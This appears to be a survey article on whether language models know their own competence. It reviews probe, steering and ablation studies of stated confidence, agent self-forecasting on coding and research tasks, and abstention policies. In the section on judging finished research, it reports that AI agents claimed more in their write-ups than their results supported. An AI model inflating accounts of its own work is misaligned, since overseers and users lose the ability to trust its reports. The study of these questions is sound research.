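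They then used interchange, copying the line break's hidden state from one question into another. Copying a state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so disruption from the swap itself can't explain the result. This is probably the best evidence that the line break's hidden state stores confidence, because the model had produced the inserted values itself and the question and answer stayed the same.

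In a third experiment, the researchers hid the answer from Gemma by replacing the answer's token embeddings with averages from other questions. Gemma's confidence ratings fell to the lowest step. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, at layer 25 only, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the control token recovered none.

The weaker steering kept Gemma's hidden states within their natural range, but the stronger steering moved them outside it, although the paper reports that these edits stayed within the range. After the stronger steering, the states had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, while the similarity between states from different questions falls below 0.998 only 5% of the time. Che and Li's objection about familiarity latents therefore applies to the stronger steering results but not to the swaps.

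### The route from answer to rating

To trace how information moved through the model, the researchers stopped chosen tokens from attending to others. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, and counted how often blocking attention changed the digit.

| Attention blocked | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the control token | about 10% | – |
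| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The final colon token attends to the line break token, which has already attended to the answer several layers earlier, so the colon apparently doesn't need to attend to the question or answer directly.

However, even the most effective block left about four-fifths of the ratings unchanged, so there must be other routes. The longer prompt gives an idea of how much they carry. There, 50% of ratings changed when no later token could attend to the last token of the answer, and 20% changed when only the line break could. The rest may pass through the instructions between the answer and the final colon, which are more than a hundred tokens long. Those tokens come after the request, so some evaluation could happen on demand there. The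 paper describes storage only as the dominant route.

It is also less certain that Gemma automatically evaluates its answers. The researchers measured hidden states while Gemma reread an answer that the prompt introduced as its own, and that introduction might have triggered an evaluation.

### What the stored value contains

Stated confidence could simply reflect how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. To test this, the researchers summarised those probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings. Adding the model's hidden state at the line break explained a further 38% at the best layer, around layer 40. Probes could also predict both the rating and whether the answer was correct from the line break at earlier layers than from the final colon.

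So the stored value contains more than the probability of the answer's tokens. The extra information helps predict the rating, but it may not help predict whether the answer is right. The average token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the rating's 0.71.

Kumaran's later study suggests that the extra information is more about whether the model will stand by its answer than whether the answer is correct. For four models answering without reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted that later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with 0.66. A probe at the end of the question,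 before the answer, reached only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this signal appears only once the model has an answer to evaluate.

The DeepMind papers call this a "second-order" account of confidence. In neuroscience, the term describes an evaluation that is partly separate from the process behind the decision. This kind of evaluation is weaker than the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require, because a model can evaluate an answer without representing any of its own states.

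### Rejecting, changing and fixing an answer

If models evaluate their answers in this way, they should be able to use the result for more than ratings. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (April 2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the line break predicts what a model does when it checks its work. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer correct or incorrect, and then answered again. Temperature was zero throughout, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

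Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, compared with 27% of the wrong answers it approved. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The researchers trained probes on the line break's hidden state at layer 30 and compared them with a baseline. The baseline combined token probabilities, stated confidence and a third measure, which was the answer's actual correctness for the first two rows below and how strongly Gemma favoured "correct" over "incorrect" for the other two. The table gives AUROCs.

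| What the predictor has to foresee | Line break | Behavioural baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma will reject its answer | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Whether it will change a wrong answer | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Whether a changed answer will be right | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The first two rows concern Gemma's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is correct, so the high scores mean that the verdict is largely settled before the prompt asks for one. Among wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (0.48). Stated confidence did better (0.74) but captured only part of the information in the hidden state. Another analysis of the same wrong answers put the probe at 0.89 instead of 0.96, still clearly above both.

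The last row is the most interesting because it shows whether the model has a better answer available. Nothing in Gemma's earlier output predicted this, and the probe predicted it only modestly, on 856 questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.77 against a baseline of 0.57. When the researchers planted wrong answers for Gemma to correct, the probe reached 0.81 to 0.86, but that test is probably easier, since Gemma can often fix a planted error by giving the answer it would have given anyway.

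A probe might also succeed by recognising hard questions from their wording. A probe at the third token of the question did not improve on the baseline, but three tokens contain too little of the question to rule this out. A better test controlled for an estimate of whether Gemma knew the answer at all, similar to Kadavath's P(IK), and a probe at the line break still improved predictions of both changes and successful corrections.

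Interventions show that the hidden state at the line break can influence Gemma's verdicts. The researchers used d′ to measure how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, with zero meaning no separation. Hiding the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. But erasing the line break's state alone had no effect on the verdicts. Erasing the state at the last token of the answer impaired them greatly, and erasing both impaired them even more in the middle layers. The two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation, so the line break is sufficient for much of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it.

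### Components that inflate the number

The DeepMind work suggests that stated confidence draws on a real evaluation of the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, April 2026) found components in two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

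The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the conversation with the true one. They then selected the cases in which this made the model much *less* confident. To measure confidence before the model wrote a number, they compared its logits for high and low ratings:

S = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

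They estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the difference in S between the two versions of the conversation. Each model has more than half a million such connections. The top 3,000 alone reproduced roughly 70% or more of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of S. The most important components were mostly MLPs in the last third of Qwen, and a mixture of MLPs and attention heads from the middle of Llama onwards. Much the same components were important for different sets of questions.

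These components seem to distinguish the model's own answer from any other answer, but hardly distinguish truth from error. In one control, the researchers replaced the model's answer with four alternatives. When a model had answered "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation, they substituted the truth ("politician"), a paraphrase of the truth ("political leader"), a plausible error ("priest") and an absurd one ("board game"). Over all the Qwen questions they tested, S fell by 8.5 for the truth, 8.2 for the paraphrase, 7.7 for the plausible error and 8.7 for the absurd one.

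Stated confidence may still depend partly on the truth, because the researchers had selected errors of a particular kind. On other questions, inserting the true answer made the model more confident. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on those questions, none of the ten most important components were among the original ten.

They also compared the inflating components with those that retrieve the facts, in Qwen on one set of questions. The overlap between the two top-ten lists was 0.18, or three shared components. The two mechanisms are therefore largely separate, but not completely, since two random sets of ten from Qwen's 612 attention heads and MLPs would usually have none in common.

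To reduce the inflation, the researchers steered the top ten components away from high confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. On multiple-choice exam questions, it fell from 0.28 to 0.19 in Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.07 in Llama. Steering more strongly than the best setting usually made calibration worse again.

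Those gains are less impressive than they look, since an overconfident model can improve its calibration just by lowering every confidence it states. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a lower score is better. For Llama on PopQA, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the calibration gap from 0.06 to 0.02 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. A standard method that rescales the stated numbers using labelled examples, without changing the network, reached a gap of 0.008. The experiment is good evidence that these components raise stated confidence, but much weaker evidence that removing their influence uncovers a better estimate.

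### A usable estimate and a distorted report

Experiments that read the hidden estimate directly give stronger evidence that it exists. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes could predict both a model's success rate over 50 attempts and its stated confidence, but the directions they found for the two were almost exactly at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information but its stated confidence does not reflect it.

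For each mathematics problem, they then steered the model's stated confidence until it matched the probe's estimate. This reduced the average calibration gap from 15–36 percentage points to 3–11. The improvement shows that the hidden states contained a usable estimate, but not that the model could have found and reported it without help, since the probe supplied the number and steering made the model state it.

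These models also rated problems before attempting them, so they had no answer to evaluate, and the storage that DeepMind found after the answer could not have happened. This may be why the internal estimate and the stated number were so far apart. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the two directions were partly opposed (−0.63). Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning, although their prompt asked for the rating first.

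*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model that predicts future events. Probes found a well-calibrated estimate from the end of the prompt onwards, but the model's stated probability was overconfident. In Gemma's error checking, too, the hidden state gave some indication of which answers the model could fix, while its stated confidence gave almost none.

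A model's stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), short remarks before the question raised stated confidence, whether they were critical, approving or irrelevant, and weakened its link to the model's token probabilities. Telling models to make their confidence match those probabilities had no significant effect. Some models often fail to give a readable confidence at all. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tried three prompts on a small model that answers questions about images, and the best prompt produced a readable confidence on one item in five. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* argues that, in the models it tested, stated confidence depends mostly on whether the final answer looks plausible and barely on errors in the steps that led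 to it.

A model that says "90%" for every question may have no internal signal of doubt, or it may have one that doesn't affect the number it states. Its statements alone can't show which is true, so a researcher would have to check its hidden states, its token probabilities or how much its answers vary. If a probe predicts the model's errors better than its stated confidence does, that still doesn't prove the model has such a signal. The probe is trained on many labelled examples and may combine cues, such as a question's difficulty, that the model never combines itself.

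### How far this extends

The evidence for the storage account comes mainly from tests of Gemma 3 27B on trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Most of the tests also worked in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, though, disrupting the line break had no effect on the rating, probably because information about confidence had built up throughout the written reasoning. The researchers didn't test small changes in wording or instructions to sound confident or unsure. Zhao and colleagues studied two models with 3 billion parameters and repeated part of the work on one with 7 billion. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, was the largest model whose internals any of these studies examined. Kumaran found that stated confidence also followed commitment more than correctness in larger models, including GPT-4o and several reasoning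 models, but that result is based only on their outputs.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that either stated or internal confidence can look better for the same answers, depending on how a researcher measures them. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) counted ten times as many cases of excessive hedging as of unjustified certainty, but this gap came mostly from a cut-off at 0.5 that calibrated stated confidence rarely crossed. Without the cut-off, stated confidence and confidence measured from behaviour differed by less than 0.01 on average.

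Stated confidence may not be linked to internal states in every model, even among models of similar size. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the internal processing of eight open models and asked each whether anything had changed and how confident it was. One model's yes-or-no answers contained no information about whether its processing had been altered, but its average confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when it had. Stated confidence distinguished real alterations from sham ones better than chance in only two of the eight models.

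## Whether self-assessment extends from facts to tasks

Nearly all the experiments on stated confidence used questions with short answers. Whether a model can give someone's birthday depends mostly on its weights, which don't change between questions. Repairing a program requires an agent, which is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line and reading the results. The agent may open dozens of files, run tests and rewrite its own changes. Any confidence it states before starting is therefore a forecast about steps it hasn't chosen and results it hasn't seen.

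Errors also build up. If a repair takes fifty steps and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the repair succeeds 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. A model that slightly overrates its reliability at each step will therefore badly overrate its chance of finishing. Real agents can notice and undo some mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but a model must then also predict how well it will recover.

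An agent can also succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In one collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, the model Laguna-XS.2 attempted 500 programming tasks ten times each, and it both succeeded and failed on 41% of them. Even an exact estimate of its success rate on such a task couldn't predict with certainty whether the next attempt would work.

### Forecasts before writing a program

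Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with single-step tasks. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 requests, each for a Python function, and asked each model for the percentage chance that it would get each function right in a single attempt. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could have very serious consequences. The models wrote the functions in a separate run. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the problem in its reasoning before giving its estimate.

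Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily from the least capable to the most capable, and AUROC appeared to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. But the least capable Claude models had low AUROCs, and most Claude models scored below several Llama and GPT models.

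A model's advance estimate of whether it can do a task can also change with the task's wording. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident they could solve. The researchers then swapped technical terms, translated the instructions out of English and changed the numbers by about 15%. When the models were given the altered problems and could call them infeasible, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did so 79% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46% of the time.

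Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence came from memorised problems. They may be right, but changing each number separately can turn a sound problem into a contradictory one, for which "infeasible" is the right verdict, and the researchers spot-checked only a tenth of the samples. The scores also count changes of verdict, not mistakes, so they are better evidence that the estimates are unstable than that they are inflated.

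### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues next tested whether experience improves the estimates and whether models act on them. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. For each, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't, and the model saw the result and its running total before the next offer.

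The tasks came from two groups, 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model played all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts at every position were solvable. Accepting or declining every contract would have earned nothing on average, while perfect foresight would have earned $0.50 per contract.

Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance on the next contract. By its own estimate, accepting is worth

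0.80 × $1 − 0.20 × $1 = $0.60

and declining is worth nothing, so it should accept. But if the model says 80% for solvable and unsolvable contracts alike, its real success rate is 50%, and accepting is worth 0.50 × $1 − 0.50 × $1 = $0. The decision follows correctly from the estimate, and the model still makes no money.

Over many contracts, the average profit in dollars is

profit = ½ (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

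A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, however well its estimates rank them. If it became more selective and accepted 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it would earn $0.20 per contract without getting any better at telling the two apart.

This is roughly what happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve and its stated chance of success fell only a little. GPT-4.1 had similar experiences but hardly changed how often it accepted offers, so its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn considerably more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet. After nine contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

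A small drop in confidence could change so many decisions because the models were averse to risk. For each level of earnings, the researchers found the stated confidence that best separated a model's acceptances from its refusals. If that threshold is 70% for a model that has earned nothing so far, then at 70% the prospect of winning a dollar just balances the prospect of losing one. Counting the gain as 1 and the loss as L,

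0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × L, so L ≈ 2.3

The model behaves as if losing a dollar is 2.3 times as bad as winning one is good. It would accept a bet with a 75% chance of winning and decline one with a 65% chance.

The thresholds correctly sorted nearly all decisions, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given estimates that were too high. They also take this as some evidence that models report their confidence reliably. This second conclusion is weaker because the model wrote its percentage and then its decision on the same line, so it may have made the decision match the number. A model that accepts nearly everything will also fit a low threshold almost perfectly, however it makes its decisions.

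The choice of tasks also limits what the result shows. Every model had solved one group of tasks and failed the other, so a model could play well by estimating how hard a task is for language models in general, without using any information specific to its own abilities.

### Estimates during longer work

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. They estimated their chance of eventually succeeding after each call and gave a final estimate after submitting their work.

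Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked on a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The final AUROC was significantly higher than the first for just four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. In the Sonnet models, it rose at first because their confidence quickly increased on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting point as their confidence also increased on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, so current agents may behave differently.

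*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about a hundred lines across four files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The estimators could read the project's files but not run code. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, followed by AUROC.

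| Model (tasks solved) | Before the work | After, ordinary review | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 35, 0.62 | 39, 0.58 | 26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 77, 0.53 | 55, 0.51 | 40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 37, 0.64 | 34, 0.55 | 20, 0.64 |

In the ordinary review, Gemini predicted 77% success on average for work that succeeded 22% of the time. Before the work, it had predicted 99%, so its estimates could hardly vary with task difficulty.

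For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer could see the finished patch. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is clear on its own. The researchers think a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. For one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success before the work and noted that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal option. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

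Outside predictors can probably do better than this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a statistical model by Ge and colleagues that uses only a task's features to predict whether agents will solve it. On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it reached an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.79 using only the problem statement. The benchmarks differ, so these results are only roughly comparable with Kaddour's 0.53 to 0.64, but they suggest that task descriptions contain useful information that models don't use in their estimates.

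Kaddour's estimators lost confidence as the work progressed, whether or not the attempt went on to succeed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. Its estimates fell slightly more on successful attempts. Barkan's Sonnet models had instead grown more confident, perhaps because they were judging their own work in progress, while Kaddour's estimators were separate copies instructed to look for signs of confusion. In both experiments, the average estimate changed a lot, but the estimates did not become much better at predicting which tasks would succeed.

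### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tested a reviewer that was told to find problems with the patch before estimating whether it was correct. On one task, a patch that also failed added one line to a library catalogue's search code. The ordinary reviewer found the addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the results, and gave it 25%.

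Across all the tasks, this instruction reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with the ordinary review. Lowering every estimate would also reduce overconfidence, so the researchers checked whether estimates fell more for incorrect patches. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for both, an average of 11 points for correct patches and 12 for incorrect ones, and rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates gave much better calibration. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two models found real faults. Chance could still explain either difference, and Gemini had only 22 successes to compare.

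A reviewer might overrate work by its own model. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's. But Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, with average confidence of 91% in them and 72% in its own. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, so both reviewers' ratings may partly reflect quality. Both reviewers were overconfident about both sets of patches.

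### Changes of direction in research tasks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured how early an agent's confidence starts to predict failure. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, searched the web to answer obscure or expert-level questions. The models could make up to 80 tool calls and reported their confidence at every step.

At the last step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities scored above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help. The agents were overconfident throughout. At the halfway point, their stated confidence averaged 77%, but only about 31% of the attempts succeeded.

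The researchers attribute the late jump to how often agents abandon one line of search for another. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for laureates' headmasters, and then for both together. Its confidence in these searches, which it later dropped, slid from 70% to 55%. At the fifth step it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence jumped to 85%.

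On the main set of questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. Before an attempt's last switch, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the answer would be right (correlations below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlations had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern held for easy and hard questions separately, so difficulty doesn't explain it.

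If this explanation is right, early confidence should be more informative in work where an agent can't easily start over. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on command-line tasks, where each action can alter files that later actions depend on. The agents switched direction much less often, and their confidence halfway through a task had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. However, these figures compare attempts at different tasks, so some of the difference could come from coding tasks whose difficulty is obvious from the start.

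Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues removed that possibility by comparing attempts at the same task by the same model. Instead of stated confidence, they used visible features of each attempt, such as error messages and repeated actions. For three Llama 3 models working on code, these features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty. In a collection of 67,000 attempts, they did no better than chance through twenty turns for a Qwen coding model with 480 billion parameters. Coding may therefore make failure easier to foresee in some agents, but it doesn't do so reliably.

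### Training an agent to forecast its result

The models in these experiments had no special training in predicting their own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do it while it played text-based games. In ALFWorld, for instance, it carries out household chores by typing commands. At each step the agent wrote an action and its confidence, c, that the whole episode would end in success. The training rewarded it for

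r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the episode eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rule favours honest estimates. If the true chance is 30%, reporting 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.43. The agent made six attempts at every task, and the training compared each attempt with the average of its group.

A step's confidence can look accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with how the attempt is going. Failed episodes tend to run on for longer, so late steps mostly belong to failures, and a rule that just lowers its score at every step will get a good AUROC. Some tasks are also easier than others. Hathidara separates these effects by changing which steps the AUROC compares:

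- **Pooled:** any step from a success with any step from a failure. Difficulty and depth (how far into the episode the step comes) can both raise the score.
- **Between tasks:** one average confidence per task, which shows whether the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones.
- **Within a task:** steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task, so difficulty can't help.
- **Within a task at the same depth:** the same comparison between steps with the same number, so the length of the episode can't help either.

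Looking only at the first three steps also removes most of the effect of depth.

In the first round of training, on recorded games, the pooled AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula using only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, higher than the trained agent in two of the three games. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that this formula could predict, the remainder still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training.

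The second round trained the agent as it played ALFWorld, where it succeeded about 20% of the time. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. On the first three steps, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, with the between-task AUROC rising from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90. It did not detectably improve at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail, where the AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after it.

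After training, the agent also recognised them sooner. In one check, the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, and it started all 64 tasks with a confidence of exactly 50%. The trained agent's first estimate, made before the game had responded to any of its actions, had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

Average calibration error fell from 0.42 to at most 0.12, but much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, close to the true success rate of 6% per step. (The per-step rate is lower than the per-episode rate because failed episodes have more steps.)

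In TextWorld, another text game, the agent did get better at telling attempts at the same task apart. The within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step (with a wide plausible range, 0.11 to 0.43) and by 0.07 over the first three steps. Every attempt at a task begins with the same description, so the first-step gain can only come from the action the agent just chose. The improvement disappeared over whole episodes.

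An agent that knows which tasks it tends to fail knows something about its own competence, but it could have learned this without introspection. Anyone watching the games could also learn which kinds of chore usually go badly.

### Judging finished research

The most recent models can still be overconfident about tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The agents claimed more in their write-ups than their results supported.

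In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded them by Epoch's standard for employees. The tasks in this series include graphic design and planning research projects. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models earned about two-thirds of the available marks. None of the six models in the November test met the standard on any task. The grades don't measure how the models judged their own work, but a model that judged its output good enough on any of these tasks would have been wrong.

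The write-ups about the training method resemble the verdicts of the reviewers reassured by a tidy patch. But a model could inflate a write-up even if it had some internal sign that its result was weak, because its training rewarded reports that sound successful. The write-up alone cannot show whether this happened or the model misjudged its result.

### How little of the evidence is internal

Almost everything known about self-assessment on tasks comes from what models write. Barkan, Kaddour, Kale and the Epoch researchers used only these outputs, while Li and Hathidara also used token probabilities, which are closer to the internal computation. Before Hathidara's training, the agent's uncertainty about its next tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three games, so the stated confidence left out information available in the model. After training, stated confidence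 was the better predictor.

Probes have found a self-assessment signal for short tasks, such as mathematics problems and single Python functions, but there is much less evidence for agents. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a linear probe on an agent's hidden state at every time step to predict whether that step belongs to a success or a failure. Such a probe might detect only that a situation is promising for any agent, and nothing about this agent's own ability. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses probes to find the step at which an attempt went wrong. The model in that study reads a finished transcript, so the task is closer to grading someone's work than to predicting its own performance.

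Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests, and their probes could not tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. They replayed the exact tokens that two agents had processed and read the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. For one of the agents, the test was sensitive enough to detect an AUROC of about 0.55, so it would have detected a strong early signal. But they looked at only four of the model's forty layers, used only linear probes and, for that agent, left out attempts longer than 16,000 tokens. They could have missed a signal that appears late in a long attempt.

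That result concerns individual attempts, so it leaves open whether an agent's hidden states contain its success rate on a task, which is the closer parallel to the probes for missing facts. None of these experiments altered such a signal in a working agent to see whether its estimates changed. It is therefore unclear whether agents are overconfident because they have no good internal estimate or because they have one and don't report it. On mathematics problems, Miao and Ungar found a usable internal estimate even though the stated one was poor, but those problems didn't involve tools or a long series of actions.

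The data for a first test already exist. The two agents that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, which gives a rough success rate for every task. A researcher could train a probe to predict that rate from the hidden state at the end of the request, before the agent acts. If the probe did better than both a classifier given only the text of the request and a probe trained on the other agent's hidden states, the hidden state would contain information specific to that agent. Asking the same agents for their confidence at the same point would then show how much of that information is reflected in their answers.

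## Using the signal to make decisions, and how it fails

A developer can use a competence signal even if the model ignores it. A small program reads the model's hidden state, estimates the chance of a right answer, and decides whether the model should answer, decline, look something up, pass the question to a stronger model or a person, or stop work. This doesn't require the model to have self-knowledge. The signal only has to be accurate enough for the decision, but that accuracy must hold on the questions people actually ask.

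### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth nothing. The rule that Kalai and colleagues derived for tests also works here. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model should give it only when

p > c / (1 + c)

Here c is the harm a wrong answer does to the user. The threshold is 75% if that harm is three times the benefit of a right answer, and 95% if it is nineteen times the benefit.

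Searching, or handing the question to a stronger model or a person, adds a third option. If this fallback is right with probability r and costs k, it is worth r − (1 − r)c − k on average. That is more than the model's own answer is worth when

p < r − k / (1 + c)

With c = 3, a search that deducts 0.2 points and gives the right answer 95% of the time scores 0.6 points on average. The model should then search whenever p is below 90%, so a good fallback raises the p needed to answer directly. But if the search succeeds only 80% of the time, it scores the same on average as declining. How useful a warning is therefore depends on the fallback, and questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the fallback too.

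The rule assumes that p is calibrated. If a probe ranks questions well but isn't calibrated, a developer can still apply the rule by labelling a sample of answers and setting the cut-off at the score where 75% of them are right.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with c = 3, a model would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. A probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and the system declines every flagged question. When the topic later changes, the probe flags only 40% of the wrong answers.

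| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 700 | 300 | 0 | −200 |
| Decline when flagged | 560 | 60 | 380 | 380 |
| The same, after the topic changes | 560 | 180 | 260 | 20 |

The probe adds c points for each wrong answer it withholds and loses one point for each right answer it withholds. With c = 3, it adds 3 × 240 − 140 = 580 points at first. After the change it adds 3 × 120 − 140 = 220, so using it still beats answering everything. With a milder penalty of c = 1, declining the questions flagged by the weakened probe lowers the score from 400 to 380.

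Someone monitoring only refusals would miss this failure. The system now declines 260 questions instead of 380, so it looks more helpful, but its wrong answers have tripled.

### Declining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* reports one of the broader tests of an abstention policy. The researchers trained a small neural network on the individual contributions of each model's circuit components (16 to 64 numbers per question) and a few summary statistics. The network estimates whether the question is answerable, and the system declines to answer if the estimate falls below a threshold chosen on separate questions.

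Across ten models and three benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy, the share of questions that the system rightly answers or rightly declines, from 69.2% to 81.4%. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. A network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components reached only 69.4% decision accuracy, so the choice of components matters.

However, the 12.2-point gain is relative to the model's own untrained preference. HaMI, a rival detector that uses full hidden states and the same training questions, averaged about 79%, around two points below the circuit. A good trained detector of another kind can therefore achieve most of the gain.

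The policy also reduces unnecessary refusals more than it reduces made-up answers. The published rates are consistent with benchmarks split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions. If the split is even, the system still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, down from 30%. Decision accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which amounts to setting c = 1. A user with c = 3 would want a stricter threshold and have to accept more refusals.

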